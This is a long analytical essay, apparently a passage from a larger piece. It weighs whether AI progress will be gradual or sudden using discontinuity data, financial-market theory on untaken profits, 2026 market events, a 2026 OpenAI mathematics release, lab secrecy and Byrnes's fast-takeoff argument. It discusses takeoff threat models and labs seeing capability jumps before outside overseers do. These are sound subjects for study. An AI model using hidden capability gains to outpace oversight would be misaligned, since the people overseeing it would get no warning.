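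AI Impacts' method leaves out a measure's first step up from zero, so it cannot detect Yudkowsky's favourite kind of example. The group argues that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some older and broader measure, such as how well people can turn resources into profit. Bitcoin is a weak counterexample by that test. It may have had no close predecessor, but it took from 2009 to 2021 to reach a total value of a trillion dollars, and Christiano considered it small even compared with the AI industry of 2021.

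AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better counterexample to smooth progress. Yudkowsky said it shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold, and that only the second was good enough to start replacing other methods. Christiano admitted that he did not know what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was small. This is his weakest answer, because academic groups had worked on protein shapes for decades and two of AlphaFold's makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 2 may still have earned little money, but it is hard to argue that nobody cared about the problem.

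The difference between humans and chimpanzees is a product of evolution, not technology. Astral Codex Ten notes that the steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to spaceships. It also calculates that the seven million years since our lineage split from the chimpanzees' correspond to about one year on the timescale of AI's history, though it calls the comparison forced. Christiano argued that chimpanzees were already exceptionally clever and that brains had been growing unusually fast in primates and birds, so the acceleration began well before humans. Yudkowsky thought this showed that primates had better mental machinery, which made a larger brain worth having, and the few facts they had were consistent with both accounts.

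The distinction between innovations and industries leaves open which of them advanced AI will be. Christiano thinks AI has already had its equivalent of the Wright Flyer, while Yudkowsky thinks the decisive invention may still be ahead, perhaps on the edge of a large industry. Yudkowsky also said he would not be so much more worried about AI than about coal or nuclear weapons if AI were just like them. He expects AI to be an exception, so a long list of technologies that progressed smoothly is only weak evidence against his view.

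### Why benchmarks may look smoother than research

Some of the smoothness of AI progress may come from how researchers behave. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of batch normalisation, the training trick Yudkowsky mentioned. Greenblatt considers it a large advance and expects that modern image programs would do much worse without it. But the paper that introduced it cut the best ImageNet error rate only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their program once they had beaten the record. Later researchers could then gain more from the same trick and set their own records.

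In this account, people use slack a little at a time because beating the record by any margin earns them credit. The result looks like what the market argument predicts, but the motive is prestige. Greenblatt concludes that smooth progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to a future with much more money at stake and different incentives. One commenter replied that such behaviour adds points to the curve without preventing a real jump, and another saw little difference between these incentives and those that will lead to AGI. Differences of a tenth of a percent may also mean little on a test with mislabelled photographs.

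*ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that most benchmark scores have no natural units, so a bend or a straight line on a graph may only reflect how the test awards points. The dispute over stones and Elo was a small example of this, in which the choice of unit helped change the figure from five years to ten.

### What base rate should one use?

On average, each trend AI Impacts studied had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump, or about 1% per decade. The rate is low partly because some trends include long periods in which little happened. But 32% of the trends had at least one such jump, and these jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress.

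AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper bound because it searched for technologies that seemed sudden. The rate is probably even lower for broad measures of value. AI Impacts also mostly examined technologies that people chose to build, so it can't show what happens to those that people deliberately hold back, which Jeffrey Heninger studied separately.

But these rates are hard to apply to AI because AI can progress so much in a year. If some measure of AI triples every year, a hundred-year jump would multiply it by about 5 × 10^47, which nobody expects. A three-year jump would multiply it by 27, which might be enough to catch governments and rival developers unprepared. AI Impacts did not count jumps of less than ten years, so its figures include no rate for the shorter jumps that matter most here.

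The findings are better evidence for a pattern than for the market mechanism. Jumps were rarer in the things people pay for, and several of the largest happened where nobody knew of the opportunity or could have profited from it. But the market mechanism depends on jumps becoming less likely when people put more effort into improving a measure, and Grace lists whether this happens as an open question. Progress can also be smooth without a market. Particle accelerators had no jump of ten years on any of the three measures AI Impacts checked, although governments paid for most of them and nobody was competing to sell what they produced.

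## Why do known profits in financial markets sometimes go untaken?

Markets can leave a known profit untaken for a long time. Yudkowsky raised this point on 20 September 2021, when share prices were falling because Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, seemed unable to pay its debts. He had read about the company's troubles several weeks earlier. In a transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he asks why foresight should make investment in AI early and smooth when it had not made markets react early and smoothly to Evergrande. Far more people can trade shares than can build cars or computer chips, let alone advanced AI, so known opportunities ought to disappear fastest in financial markets. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid and the American mortgage crisis.

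Christiano replied the next day that the market had fallen 1.5% between Friday's close and Tuesday's opening, after drifting down 2.5% over the previous two weeks, and told readers to draw whatever lesson they wanted. By those figures, the market fell more before the sudden dip than during it, though a two-week drift can have many causes. Yudkowsky answered that 2% was close to noise and that he had meant the wider swings in assets more closely connected with Evergrande, for which neither of them gave figures.

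Evergrande is a weak test of market efficiency because an efficient price can fall suddenly when bad news arrives. Yudkowsky allowed for this and complained mainly that the markets were late. To show that, he would need evidence that people who sell on early warnings make money on average, counting the warnings about companies that then recover. Covid is a better case for him. American share prices reached a record on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China had sealed off Wuhan, and then fell by about a third in five weeks.

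Economists have several explanations for why informed traders might not act on what they know. Some apply to AI developers much better than others.

### Why some profit has to remain

Arbitrageurs are traders who make money by correcting wrong prices. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that they cannot correct prices perfectly if research costs money. If a share's price already revealed everything that research could uncover, anyone could learn it for free from the price, so nobody would pay for research. But that situation could not last, because without research the price would contain no information, and the first person to do some would profit.

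In their model, the return on a risky asset is θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay try to work out θ from the price, but they can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or only a temporary shortage of the asset. People keep switching to research until informed and uninformed traders expect to do equally well after costs. At that point

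1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

The left-hand side is the share of the variation in θ that is not reflected in the price. On the right, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, about 10.5% of what research could reveal is not reflected in the price. If the cost of research halves, that share falls to about 5.1%. Grossman and Stiglitz call this an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

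AI developers run experiments to find out which methods will keep working at a larger scale, and these experiments can be expensive. If rivals could copy every result for free as soon as it appeared, no developer would gain by paying for the experiments. Some slack therefore has to remain to reward whoever looks for it.

That gives little support to the idea of a large, sudden release. In the formula, the hidden share depends on how much research costs relative to what it reveals, so little stays hidden when research is cheap. A large store of slack could stay hidden only if it were expensive to find or if the people who could find it had some other reason not to look. The model also applies more to slack that nobody has investigated than to visible slack.

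### Trading with other people's money

A trader may know that a price is wrong and still be unable to profit from it. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) begins with two nearly identical contracts for German government bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys the first, sells the second and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges. If the prices meet, the trade earns 5,000 marks. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the arbitrageur must immediately pay 5,000 marks in cash, even though the trade will make money in the end. Without the cash, the arbitrageur has to close the trade at a loss.

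The problem gets worse when the money belongs to clients who don't understand the trade. Suppose a fund buys a million units of some asset at $80 each, knowing that each will be worth $100 in a year. The expected return is 25%. The price then falls to $60. The clients see that their $80 million has become $60 million, and they can't tell whether the manager is unlucky or incompetent, so they withdraw $20 million. To pay them, the fund has to sell a third of its units, just as the expected return on each one has risen to

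100 / 60 − 1 = 67%.

The fund is selling when it ought to be buying, and its sales may push the price down further. When the price reaches $100, the remaining units are worth $66.7 million. With the money already withdrawn, the clients have $86.7 million, a profit of $6.7 million instead of the $20 million they would have made by waiting.

Shleifer and Vishny describe the clients' behaviour with a number, a, which measures how strongly they react to past results. If a fund has invested all its money, then after a price change it has

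F₂ = F₁ × [1 − a(1 − p₂/p₁)]

where F₁ is the money it started with, p₁ the old price and p₂ the new one. With a = 1, the fund bears the loss but nobody withdraws anything. In the example the fund goes from $80 million to $40 million after a 25% fall in price, so a = 2. The clients need not be foolish to behave this way, because a loss really is some evidence of a bad manager. Managers who expect such withdrawals buy less in the first place. As a result, informed traders may be least able to correct prices when the prices are most wrong.

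AI developers also spend other people's money on projects that most investors can't judge. If a costly training run disappoints, investors may refuse to pay for another, even when researchers think they know what went wrong and how to fix it. The backers of the Atlantic telegraph also struggled to raise money after their first cable failed. Of the explanations economists have offered for untaken profits, this one applies most directly to AI, and it matters most for developers with no other business to fund them.

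### Waiting for one another

Arbitrageurs may leave an error alone even when they have plenty of money to correct it. In April 1999, for example, the shares of Priceline.com, an internet company that sold air tickets, were worth $30 billion, more than those of all the major American airlines together. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, ask how such a price could survive when many professional traders agreed that it was wrong.

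In one model, traders leave known profits untaken because they are waiting for one another. The price corrects only after a certain proportion of informed traders have acted. Traders discover the pricing error at different times, and none of them knows how many others have found it. Acting early is expensive, because a trader betting on a fall has to sell borrowed shares (called selling short) and pay for the loan until the price drops. Each trader therefore delays until the others seem likely to act soon. The error lasts longer if the position costs more to hold or if news of the error spreads more slowly.

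Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, add that an informed trader can make more money by holding an overpriced share while it rises and trying to sell just before the crash, at the risk of selling too late and losing the gains. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed an $8.2 billion fund for George Soros, knew that technology shares were overvalued but held them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. A bubble can continue even after every informed trader knows about it, until some news prompts them all to sell at the same time. The news may contain little information and still cause a crash, because its main effect is to coordinate the sellers.

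Yudkowsky's challenge depends most on this result. Many people can see the opportunity and have enough money to take it, yet the correction comes late and all at once. If AI developers behaved the same way, a method could sit unused for years until one striking demonstration persuaded all of them to scale it up together.

But developers have much less reason to wait for one another. A trader who bets against a bubble earns nothing until others join in, whereas a developer who scales up a good method gets a better model even if every rival ignores it. Waiting is also riskier for the developer, who may lose customers to whoever moves first. The closest parallel to the traders' problem is in projects that need several industries to invest together. For example, a power company may not want to build a plant until it expects data centres to buy the electricity, and the data centres' owners may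 be waiting for the plant.

One result in the 2002 model supports the gradualists. A larger pricing error gives each trader a stronger reason to act, so the price corrects sooner, and beyond a certain size traders do not wait at all. If something similar holds for AI, small amounts of slack could last for some time, but slack that is very profitable to exploit should not.

Traders can also avoid waiting by making their evidence public. *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* reports on people with little money of their own who did this after putting a lot of work into identifying overvalued companies. Other investors could check the evidence and act on it, so the price fell and the researchers profited. A small AI laboratory can do something comparable by scaling a method up a little, publishing the results and using them to raise money for a larger attempt. That would use up the slack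 in stages, as Christiano expects.

### How much profit survives publication?

The theories explain why some profit might remain, but they can't be used to predict how much. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured how much remained for 97 patterns in share returns identified by 80 published studies. One of the best-known patterns is momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well. For most of the patterns, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that the pattern favoured most and selling short the fifth it favoured least.

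| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

Some patterns have longer records than others, so the fairest comparison is between each pattern's returns and its own earlier returns. On that basis, returns were 26% lower after the original study's data ended and 58% lower after publication. Researchers who search enough old data will find some patterns that are there only by luck, and these disappear in new data. Luck can explain at most the 26% fall, and early trading may explain part of it, since some traders probably heard about the research before it was published. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to people who learned of the patterns from the publications and traded on them.

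If luck explains all of the first fall, then 74% of the original return was real, and publication removed a little over two fifths of that. The rest remained, on average, in the data after publication, which covered thirteen years for a typical pattern. Returns fell most for the patterns that had been most profitable. They fell less in shares that were hard to trade or risky to hold, as the theory of limits to arbitrage predicts.

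Publication lets everybody learn what only a few people knew, so this is about as close as finance comes to a test of what happens to visible slack. The result counts against the view that a known profit must disappear quickly. But some of the remaining return may be payment for risk, or only enough to cover the cost of trading, in which case nobody is neglecting an opportunity. The averages also can't show how suddenly the profits fell. The same percentages probably don't apply to AI, where no one has followed a comparable set of published methods to see how soon developers use them.

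### Building is different from trading

The fund that bought at $80 was right about the asset but still lost most of its profit, because it depended on other people's opinion of the price. A developer building a product has to persuade investors to pay for the work, unless it can use its own profits, and then persuade customers to buy the result. But it doesn't have to wait for the share market to agree that its method was undervalued.

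This weakens Yudkowsky's comparison. Some of the reasons traders leave profits untaken are specific to trading, so people in a field with higher barriers to entry are not necessarily slower to use what they know. He is right that fewer people can build AI than can buy shares, and building has its own difficulties. A trader can test an idea with a small purchase and sell the next day, while a half-built data centre may be of little use.

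Another difference is that nobody can sell slack short. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* considers a similar case, an imaginary town where houses cost too much. A sensible investor may be sure that prices will fall but can't borrow somebody's house, sell it and buy it back later, so prices can stay too high while optimists bid against one another. A house that is clearly too cheap won't stay on the market, because any investor can buy it.

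Yudkowsky calls a market inexploitable when some of its prices are predictably wrong but people who know this can't make money from it. In an efficient market, by contrast, nobody can predict that a price is too high or too low.

AI methods, like the houses, can't be sold short. Someone who thinks developers are wasting money on a fashionable method could short shares in a large technology company, but this is a poor substitute because the company does many other things. If they think a method is underrated, however, they can build with it. The lack of short-selling should therefore cause too much spending on bad methods more often than it leaves good ones unused. This means Yudkowsky's own reasoning supports Christiano's view, as long as enough firms have the money and skill to build with underrated methods.

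The book's third term, adequacy, is about whether a system does the cheap and useful things that outsiders want done. Yudkowsky imagines that people whose winter depression doesn't respond to an ordinary treatment lamp could be cured by putting up about 130 bright bulbs in their homes, and asks whether anyone would have checked. A study needs a researcher, who may want citations, and a funder, who may want prestige. If it's unlikely to bring either, it may never happen, even if it would help millions of people and nobody involved is stupid.

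AI slack can go unused for the same reason. A developer might know how to make a model much more useful to poor farmers but have no way to earn money from doing so, and its investors would have no reason to object if it worked on something else. This is consistent with the market argument, which covers only slack that earns money for the people who use it. An AI industry could use all of that slack promptly and still leave much other useful work undone.

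### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shleifer and Vishny's theory was tested in the autumn of 2026, when investors became less willing to pay for AI. Lenders pulled back first. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June but only $23 billion in September.

On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributes this partly to the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which came to as much as $828 billion for the year. In the third quarter, all but Microsoft had spent more on buildings and equipment than their operations brought in. A poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed. The Guardian estimated that Nasdaq-listed shares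 had by then lost about $2 trillion since the start of October, according to EconoTimes' *AI Spending Concerns Push U.S. Tech Stocks Lower After Earnings Reports* (2026).

A larger fall came on 5 November, two days after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Makers of chips and networking equipment were hit especially hard (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*).

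The loss of funding hurt some builders much more than others, and the most exposed were the neoclouds, companies that rent out AI computing power and do little else. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, quotes Elon Musk as saying that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk's company SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for AI chips, and he said it could do so because of its income from rockets and satellite internet. He has an interest in making his rivals look weak, but the fall in lending is consistent with his claim.

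Gibson (2026), in *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure*, reported in December that neoclouds' revenue was growing at a record rate, and that Anthropic alone had committed about $45 billion to one, Nscale, and $35 billion to another, Lambda. But the neoclouds were spending far more cash than they earned. A company in that position can have buyers waiting and still be unable to build, much as the fund in the example could not keep an asset it knew was cheap.

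Whether spending plans changed depends on the firm. The largest firms did not cut back at first. Kitson (2026), in *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled that they would keep investing in data centres and chips. But they did so before the fall of 5 November, so their statements can't show how they responded to it.

By December, Bloomberg Intelligence had cut its forecast of the neoclouds' capital spending for 2027 to 2030 by some 40%, from $1.27 trillion to about $755 billion, according to a Chinese-language report, CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40%* (2026). Bloomberg cut its forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. These are outside estimates, not the companies' own plans, and they reflect trouble with permits and construction as well as with money. Under the lower forecast, the neoclouds' spending still grows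 by about 40% in 2027 and by less than 10% in 2028. But CFi.CN reported that the cuts deepened investors' worries about a slowdown in data-centre building and put pressure on AI-related investments.

The difference between the neoclouds and Amazon fits Shleifer and Vishny's model, since firms that rely on outside money suffer most when it is withdrawn. But the traders in their model know that the asset is worth $100, whereas nobody knows what a data centre planned for 2028 will be worth. The votes against data centres gave investors real information about how easily companies could build them. If investors were right that some of the projects would lose money, cancelling those projects left no profit untaken.

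Even if the investors were wrong, the chips that neoclouds already own will not necessarily sit idle. Feeley expects financially strong companies with their own power supplies to buy the failing firms' sites at a discount. A data centre can keep running under a new owner, so a wave of bankruptcies might leave most of the existing computing power in use but owned by fewer companies.

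## What happens when the slack is secret or unknown?

An AI developer may leave slack unused because it is short of money or because it has never heard of the method. Some slack is public, some is private to one firm, and some is unknown, meaning that a method would work on today's computers but nobody has thought of it.

The argument for early use assumes that rivals can see the opportunity and take it, and secrecy prevents both. The owner still wants the profit but can take its time. If nobody knows about the slack, nobody has a motive to exploit it. When exploitation begins then depends on when somebody has the idea, and the first user may find a large amount of slack available.

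### Smooth inside the firm, sudden outside

A firm can use its own secret in small steps while everyone else sees one large step. Suppose a laboratory improves its models every week but releases one only every six months. AI Impacts would not call these releases discontinuities if the laboratory kept to its old pace, because its measure subtracts the time since the previous data point. But if the laboratory works at s times the old pace for T years between releases, the next release will be

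(s − 1) × T

years ahead of the trend. At three times the old pace for six months, that is one year. If the firm had also been holding something back from earlier releases, the jump would be larger.

The laboratory may never release the model and could instead use it for its own research. Outsiders would then see nothing until the results reached them. Progress would still be as smooth as Christiano expects, but smooth progress is reassuring because it gives warning, and here only the laboratory's staff would get that warning.

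### The mathematics release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that nobody outside the company could use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the manuscripts covered 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as a ChatGPT Pro subscriber can use in three hours.

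*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. Even if each failure cost as much as a success, the whole attempt would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million. Many universities could have paid that, but they didn't have the model.

OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and reported solving special cases of another 27%. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI withdrew three of the other papers because a sign error ruined an argument in one and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also had to repair fourteen papers, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

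The most admired result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its nontrivial zeros all lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. Mathematicians had previously excluded them only from thin, narrowing regions at the strip's edges. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8, which rules out a quarter of the strip. This proof was one of two results that did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

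Mathematicians saw this as more than ordinary progress. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that one proof would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought the zeta result "complete science fiction". Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about which problems are hard even to solve approximately. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she found the model's proof horribly written and built on a bizarre new code.

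But the release had several precursors. In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, as *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) recounts. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved a conjecture on a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about distances between points in the plane. Around the start of August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from an internal version of its next model, Astra. The computing needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen wrote that this batch affected him in a way that the earlier announcements had not.

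On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for about ninety years, one of seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The same model later wrote the October papers. By 21 September it had solved more than a hundred open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Nine mathematicians formed an independent group, AGMAI, which announced on its website that it was advising OpenAI on how to release a large number of significant results. The day before the release, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* that long-standing problems were falling "one after another". Anyone who followed the subject knew that a big batch of results was coming, but not which problems it included.

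OpenAI kept this slack to itself for only a few weeks. It began training the model on 28 August, and the Navier–Stokes solution came eight days later. The manuscripts that Aaronson and Retraction Watch link to are dated from 18 September onwards, and the October release came 39 days after training began. Not much hidden slack could have built up in that time unless progress inside the company was extremely fast.

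The jump seems to have been sudden inside OpenAI too. The company described a "step change in performance" in its internal model and said that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians. The jump that outsiders saw in October was therefore partly one that insiders had seen in September, and secrecy can't explain why insiders saw a jump. This is some evidence for Yudkowsky's side.

A gradualist has two good replies. First, proving theorems earns very little, so this is closer to winning at Go than to the broad measures of value the argument is about. Second, the number of solved problems depends on how many OpenAI tried. The model succeeded on about 9% of its 4,000 problems, a lower rate than the 45% OpenAI had reported earlier. If OpenAI had tried only 400 equally hard problems, it would have had about 37 results to publish, and mathematicians would probably have been much less shocked.

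### How long do secrets last?

AGMAI disliked the private testing as well as the sudden release. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked laboratories to stop trying advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. Constantin quotes the group's warning of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". How serious the problem is depends on how far ahead the laboratories are.

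Leading AI laboratories are usually months ahead of their own customers. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023. In July 2025 one of its experimental models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that staff at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result was so new it had surprised many of the company's own researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports that OpenAI did not intend to release a model of that kind for several months.

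Astra was released more quickly. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) dates the release to the week of 8 September, about five weeks after OpenAI published results from the internal version. Companies chose to discuss these cases, so the cases may not be typical, and outsiders can seldom check. Even when the independent evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

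In the 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed about a hundred American firms and found that rivals typically knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. AI secrets probably leak faster, because many of the leading laboratories are in California, where the law lets employees move straight to a competitor, and because researchers want to publish. A rival can also train its own model on the answers of a released one, copying some of the released model's abilities without learning how its developer produced them.

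Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough for others to do it. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes how Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI. They had a breakthrough on 15 August. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the million-dollar problems, and it set its new model to work on all the ones still open. The agents solved Navier–Stokes in about 88 hours.

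A vague rumour reached a rival in 17 days, and the rival redirected its computers at once. It is disputed whether more than a rumour leaked. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into one of OpenAI's coding tools, and Buckmaster asked whether the company had trained the model on the drafts. OpenAI told him the model did not look up users' data, but he says he got no answer about training.

Copying a whole model takes longer. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and its training method. DeepSeek's model was open-weight, meaning anyone could download the numbers that make it work and run it independently. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later it estimated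 an average gap of about three months, though it had changed its measure. The best open-weight models of late 2026, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind.

That lag is measured from a model's release, so the full delay also includes the months the developer kept the model private. If a laboratory holds a model for two to seven months and open-weight developers need another three to six, the public gets a free equivalent five to thirteen months after insiders first get access. Aaronson expects the ability to do research mathematics to spread in the same way, to anyone with an ordinary subscription.

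So most private slack in AI probably lasts months rather than years. If progress is steady, that is too short for a very large jump. It is more worrying if the secret itself speeds up research. If a private model made its owner's progress ten times as fast, six months of secrecy would put the next release four and a half years ahead of trend, and the work that rivals could see and copy would be long out of date.

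### Do asset prices reveal hidden slack?

If some people knew of a lot of slack, they might trade on it, and prices might then reveal what they knew. Fama's strong form of the efficient market hypothesis implies that prices would reveal it, but that form has the least support. Employees of an AI laboratory would also find it hard to turn a technical secret into a clear bet. Prices can still show what investors as a whole expect.

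Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for these expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which grew out of an essay they published in January 2023, starts from a standard rule about saving:

r = δ + x + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of human extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person gets richer. Suppose δ is 1% and γ is 1. With 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people expected 20% growth, it would be 21%. If they expected 2% growth but a 10% yearly chance of extinction, it would be 13%. People who expect to be very rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher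 interest.

This test doesn't require investors to agree about whether AI will be wonderful or terrible, because both prospects push real interest rates up. The three economists also compared countries and found that real rates were higher where people expected faster growth. In January 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid roughly 1.5% a year. The economists concluded that the market did not expect either kind of transformative AI within thirty years.

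Investors may have been wrong. Few bond traders know much about AI, and an informed trader who bets on higher rates may have to wait years for others to agree, facing the difficulties that Shleifer and Vishny describe. The rule also treats the population as one average person. If AI is likely to make a few people rich and put many out of work, those at risk may save more out of fear, which would lower rates. By 2025 the same bonds paid about a percentage point more, but government borrowing could explain the increase as well as AI could.

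In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) ran a narrower test, examining how American bond yields moved around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. If a release had revealed that AI was further along than investors thought, the rule above would suggest higher yields. Yields typically fell instead, mostly on long-term bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. This happened with ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds.

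In their model, such a fall means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought extreme outcomes (extinction or an economy of plenty) less likely. Investors may have suspected more hidden slack than the releases revealed. The falls may also be chance, because there were few major releases in two years and other economic news moves bond yields every day. In an efficient market, releases should not fall short of expectations on average, so a run of falls suggests either luck or investors who were slow to learn.

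The largest single price movement came from slack that was already public. On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in any company's history on the American stock market. The usual explanation is DeepSeek's reasoning model, which seemed to show that developers could build good AI with far fewer chips. Shares in Vistra and Constellation, two American power companies that hoped to supply data centres, fell by more than a fifth, which fits that explanation.

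But DeepSeek had published the model a week earlier, on 20 January, and American traders had four full days to react. DeepSeek had released the underlying language model in December, with a report that put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. The main change over the weekend was that DeepSeek got more attention, as its app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart. This looks like the pattern in Abreu and Brunnermeier's models, where news that contains little information makes many traders sell together. It is also a better example than Evergrande of what Yudkowsky complained about.

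Traders may instead have needed a week to find experts who could check DeepSeek's figures. Or they may have been right to ignore the news at first and wrong to panic later, because cheaper AI can increase use enough to raise total demand for chips. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day and passed their old price by the summer. Investors couldn't agree on whether a more efficient method was good or bad for Nvidia, so its share price is a poor way to detect such methods before anyone announces them.

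### Slack that nobody has found

Market prices can't reflect a discovery that nobody has made. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that an enormous one is probably still to come. ("Foom" is slang for an AI becoming vastly more capable almost at once.) He cites the human brain as evidence that it is possible. People invented science, industry and space travel without a teacher who already knew how, and Byrnes thinks the core of the learning method behind this is fairly simple. He doesn't think today's language models have it.

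He expects the method to need very little computing by the standards of current AI. The computers needed to run it already exist in huge numbers, so whoever found it would have a lot of hardware slack from the first day. He also guesses that getting from the first version that looks impressive to one much better than humans at nearly everything would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research, or at most a year for thirty researchers.

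Byrnes argues that a weaker version would not come first and make money. Language models were useful early because they imitate text by people who already know things. A system that has to work everything out for itself gets no such help. Until it learns very well, it is worse than a language model at every job a customer would pay for, so investors ignore it. By the time it is useful at all, it has most of what it needs to go much further.

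AI Impacts had allowed for this exception in its reply to the brain-scaling argument. Byrnes accepts that people take profits they can see, but he denies that they can see this one. Enormous spending on language models doesn't help if the method lies elsewhere. But his estimate of the remaining work is a guess, and the whole case depends on it. If the gap were 3,000 person-years, a team of three hundred would need a decade, and rivals would have time to notice.

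### Are valuable secrets common?

The gradualists had faced a similar argument in September 2021. In a discussion transcribed by Christiano and colleagues, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked them to imagine an undiscovered algorithm that could run on modest computers and reason about science as well as a person. He said the history of ship sizes can't settle whether such an algorithm exists. In a later transcript by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, he added that "even a perfectly efficient market isn't omniscient". Physics happened to make the atomic bomb a vast project that needed rare materials. If the bomb had been easy to build but hard to think of, one obscure scientist might have built the first one.

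Bensinger thought Yudkowsky's and Christiano's camps disagreed about how often people find valuable secrets, and he used the Wright brothers as an example. As he understood Yudkowsky's view, the brothers knew something important that others did not. As he understood Christiano's, many people knew roughly where to look but could see that the first aeroplane wouldn't make anyone rich, and the brothers were unusual only in not caring about the money.

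Christiano replied that it usually takes a lot of work to make something valuable, and that more people do the work when the rewards are bigger. The more people have searched an area, the more confident he is that no small idea there will have a big effect. Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but said that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that a group of core researchers often works badly once it has more than about 50 members. If he is right, a crowded field has less of an advantage over a small team than you would expect from its budget.

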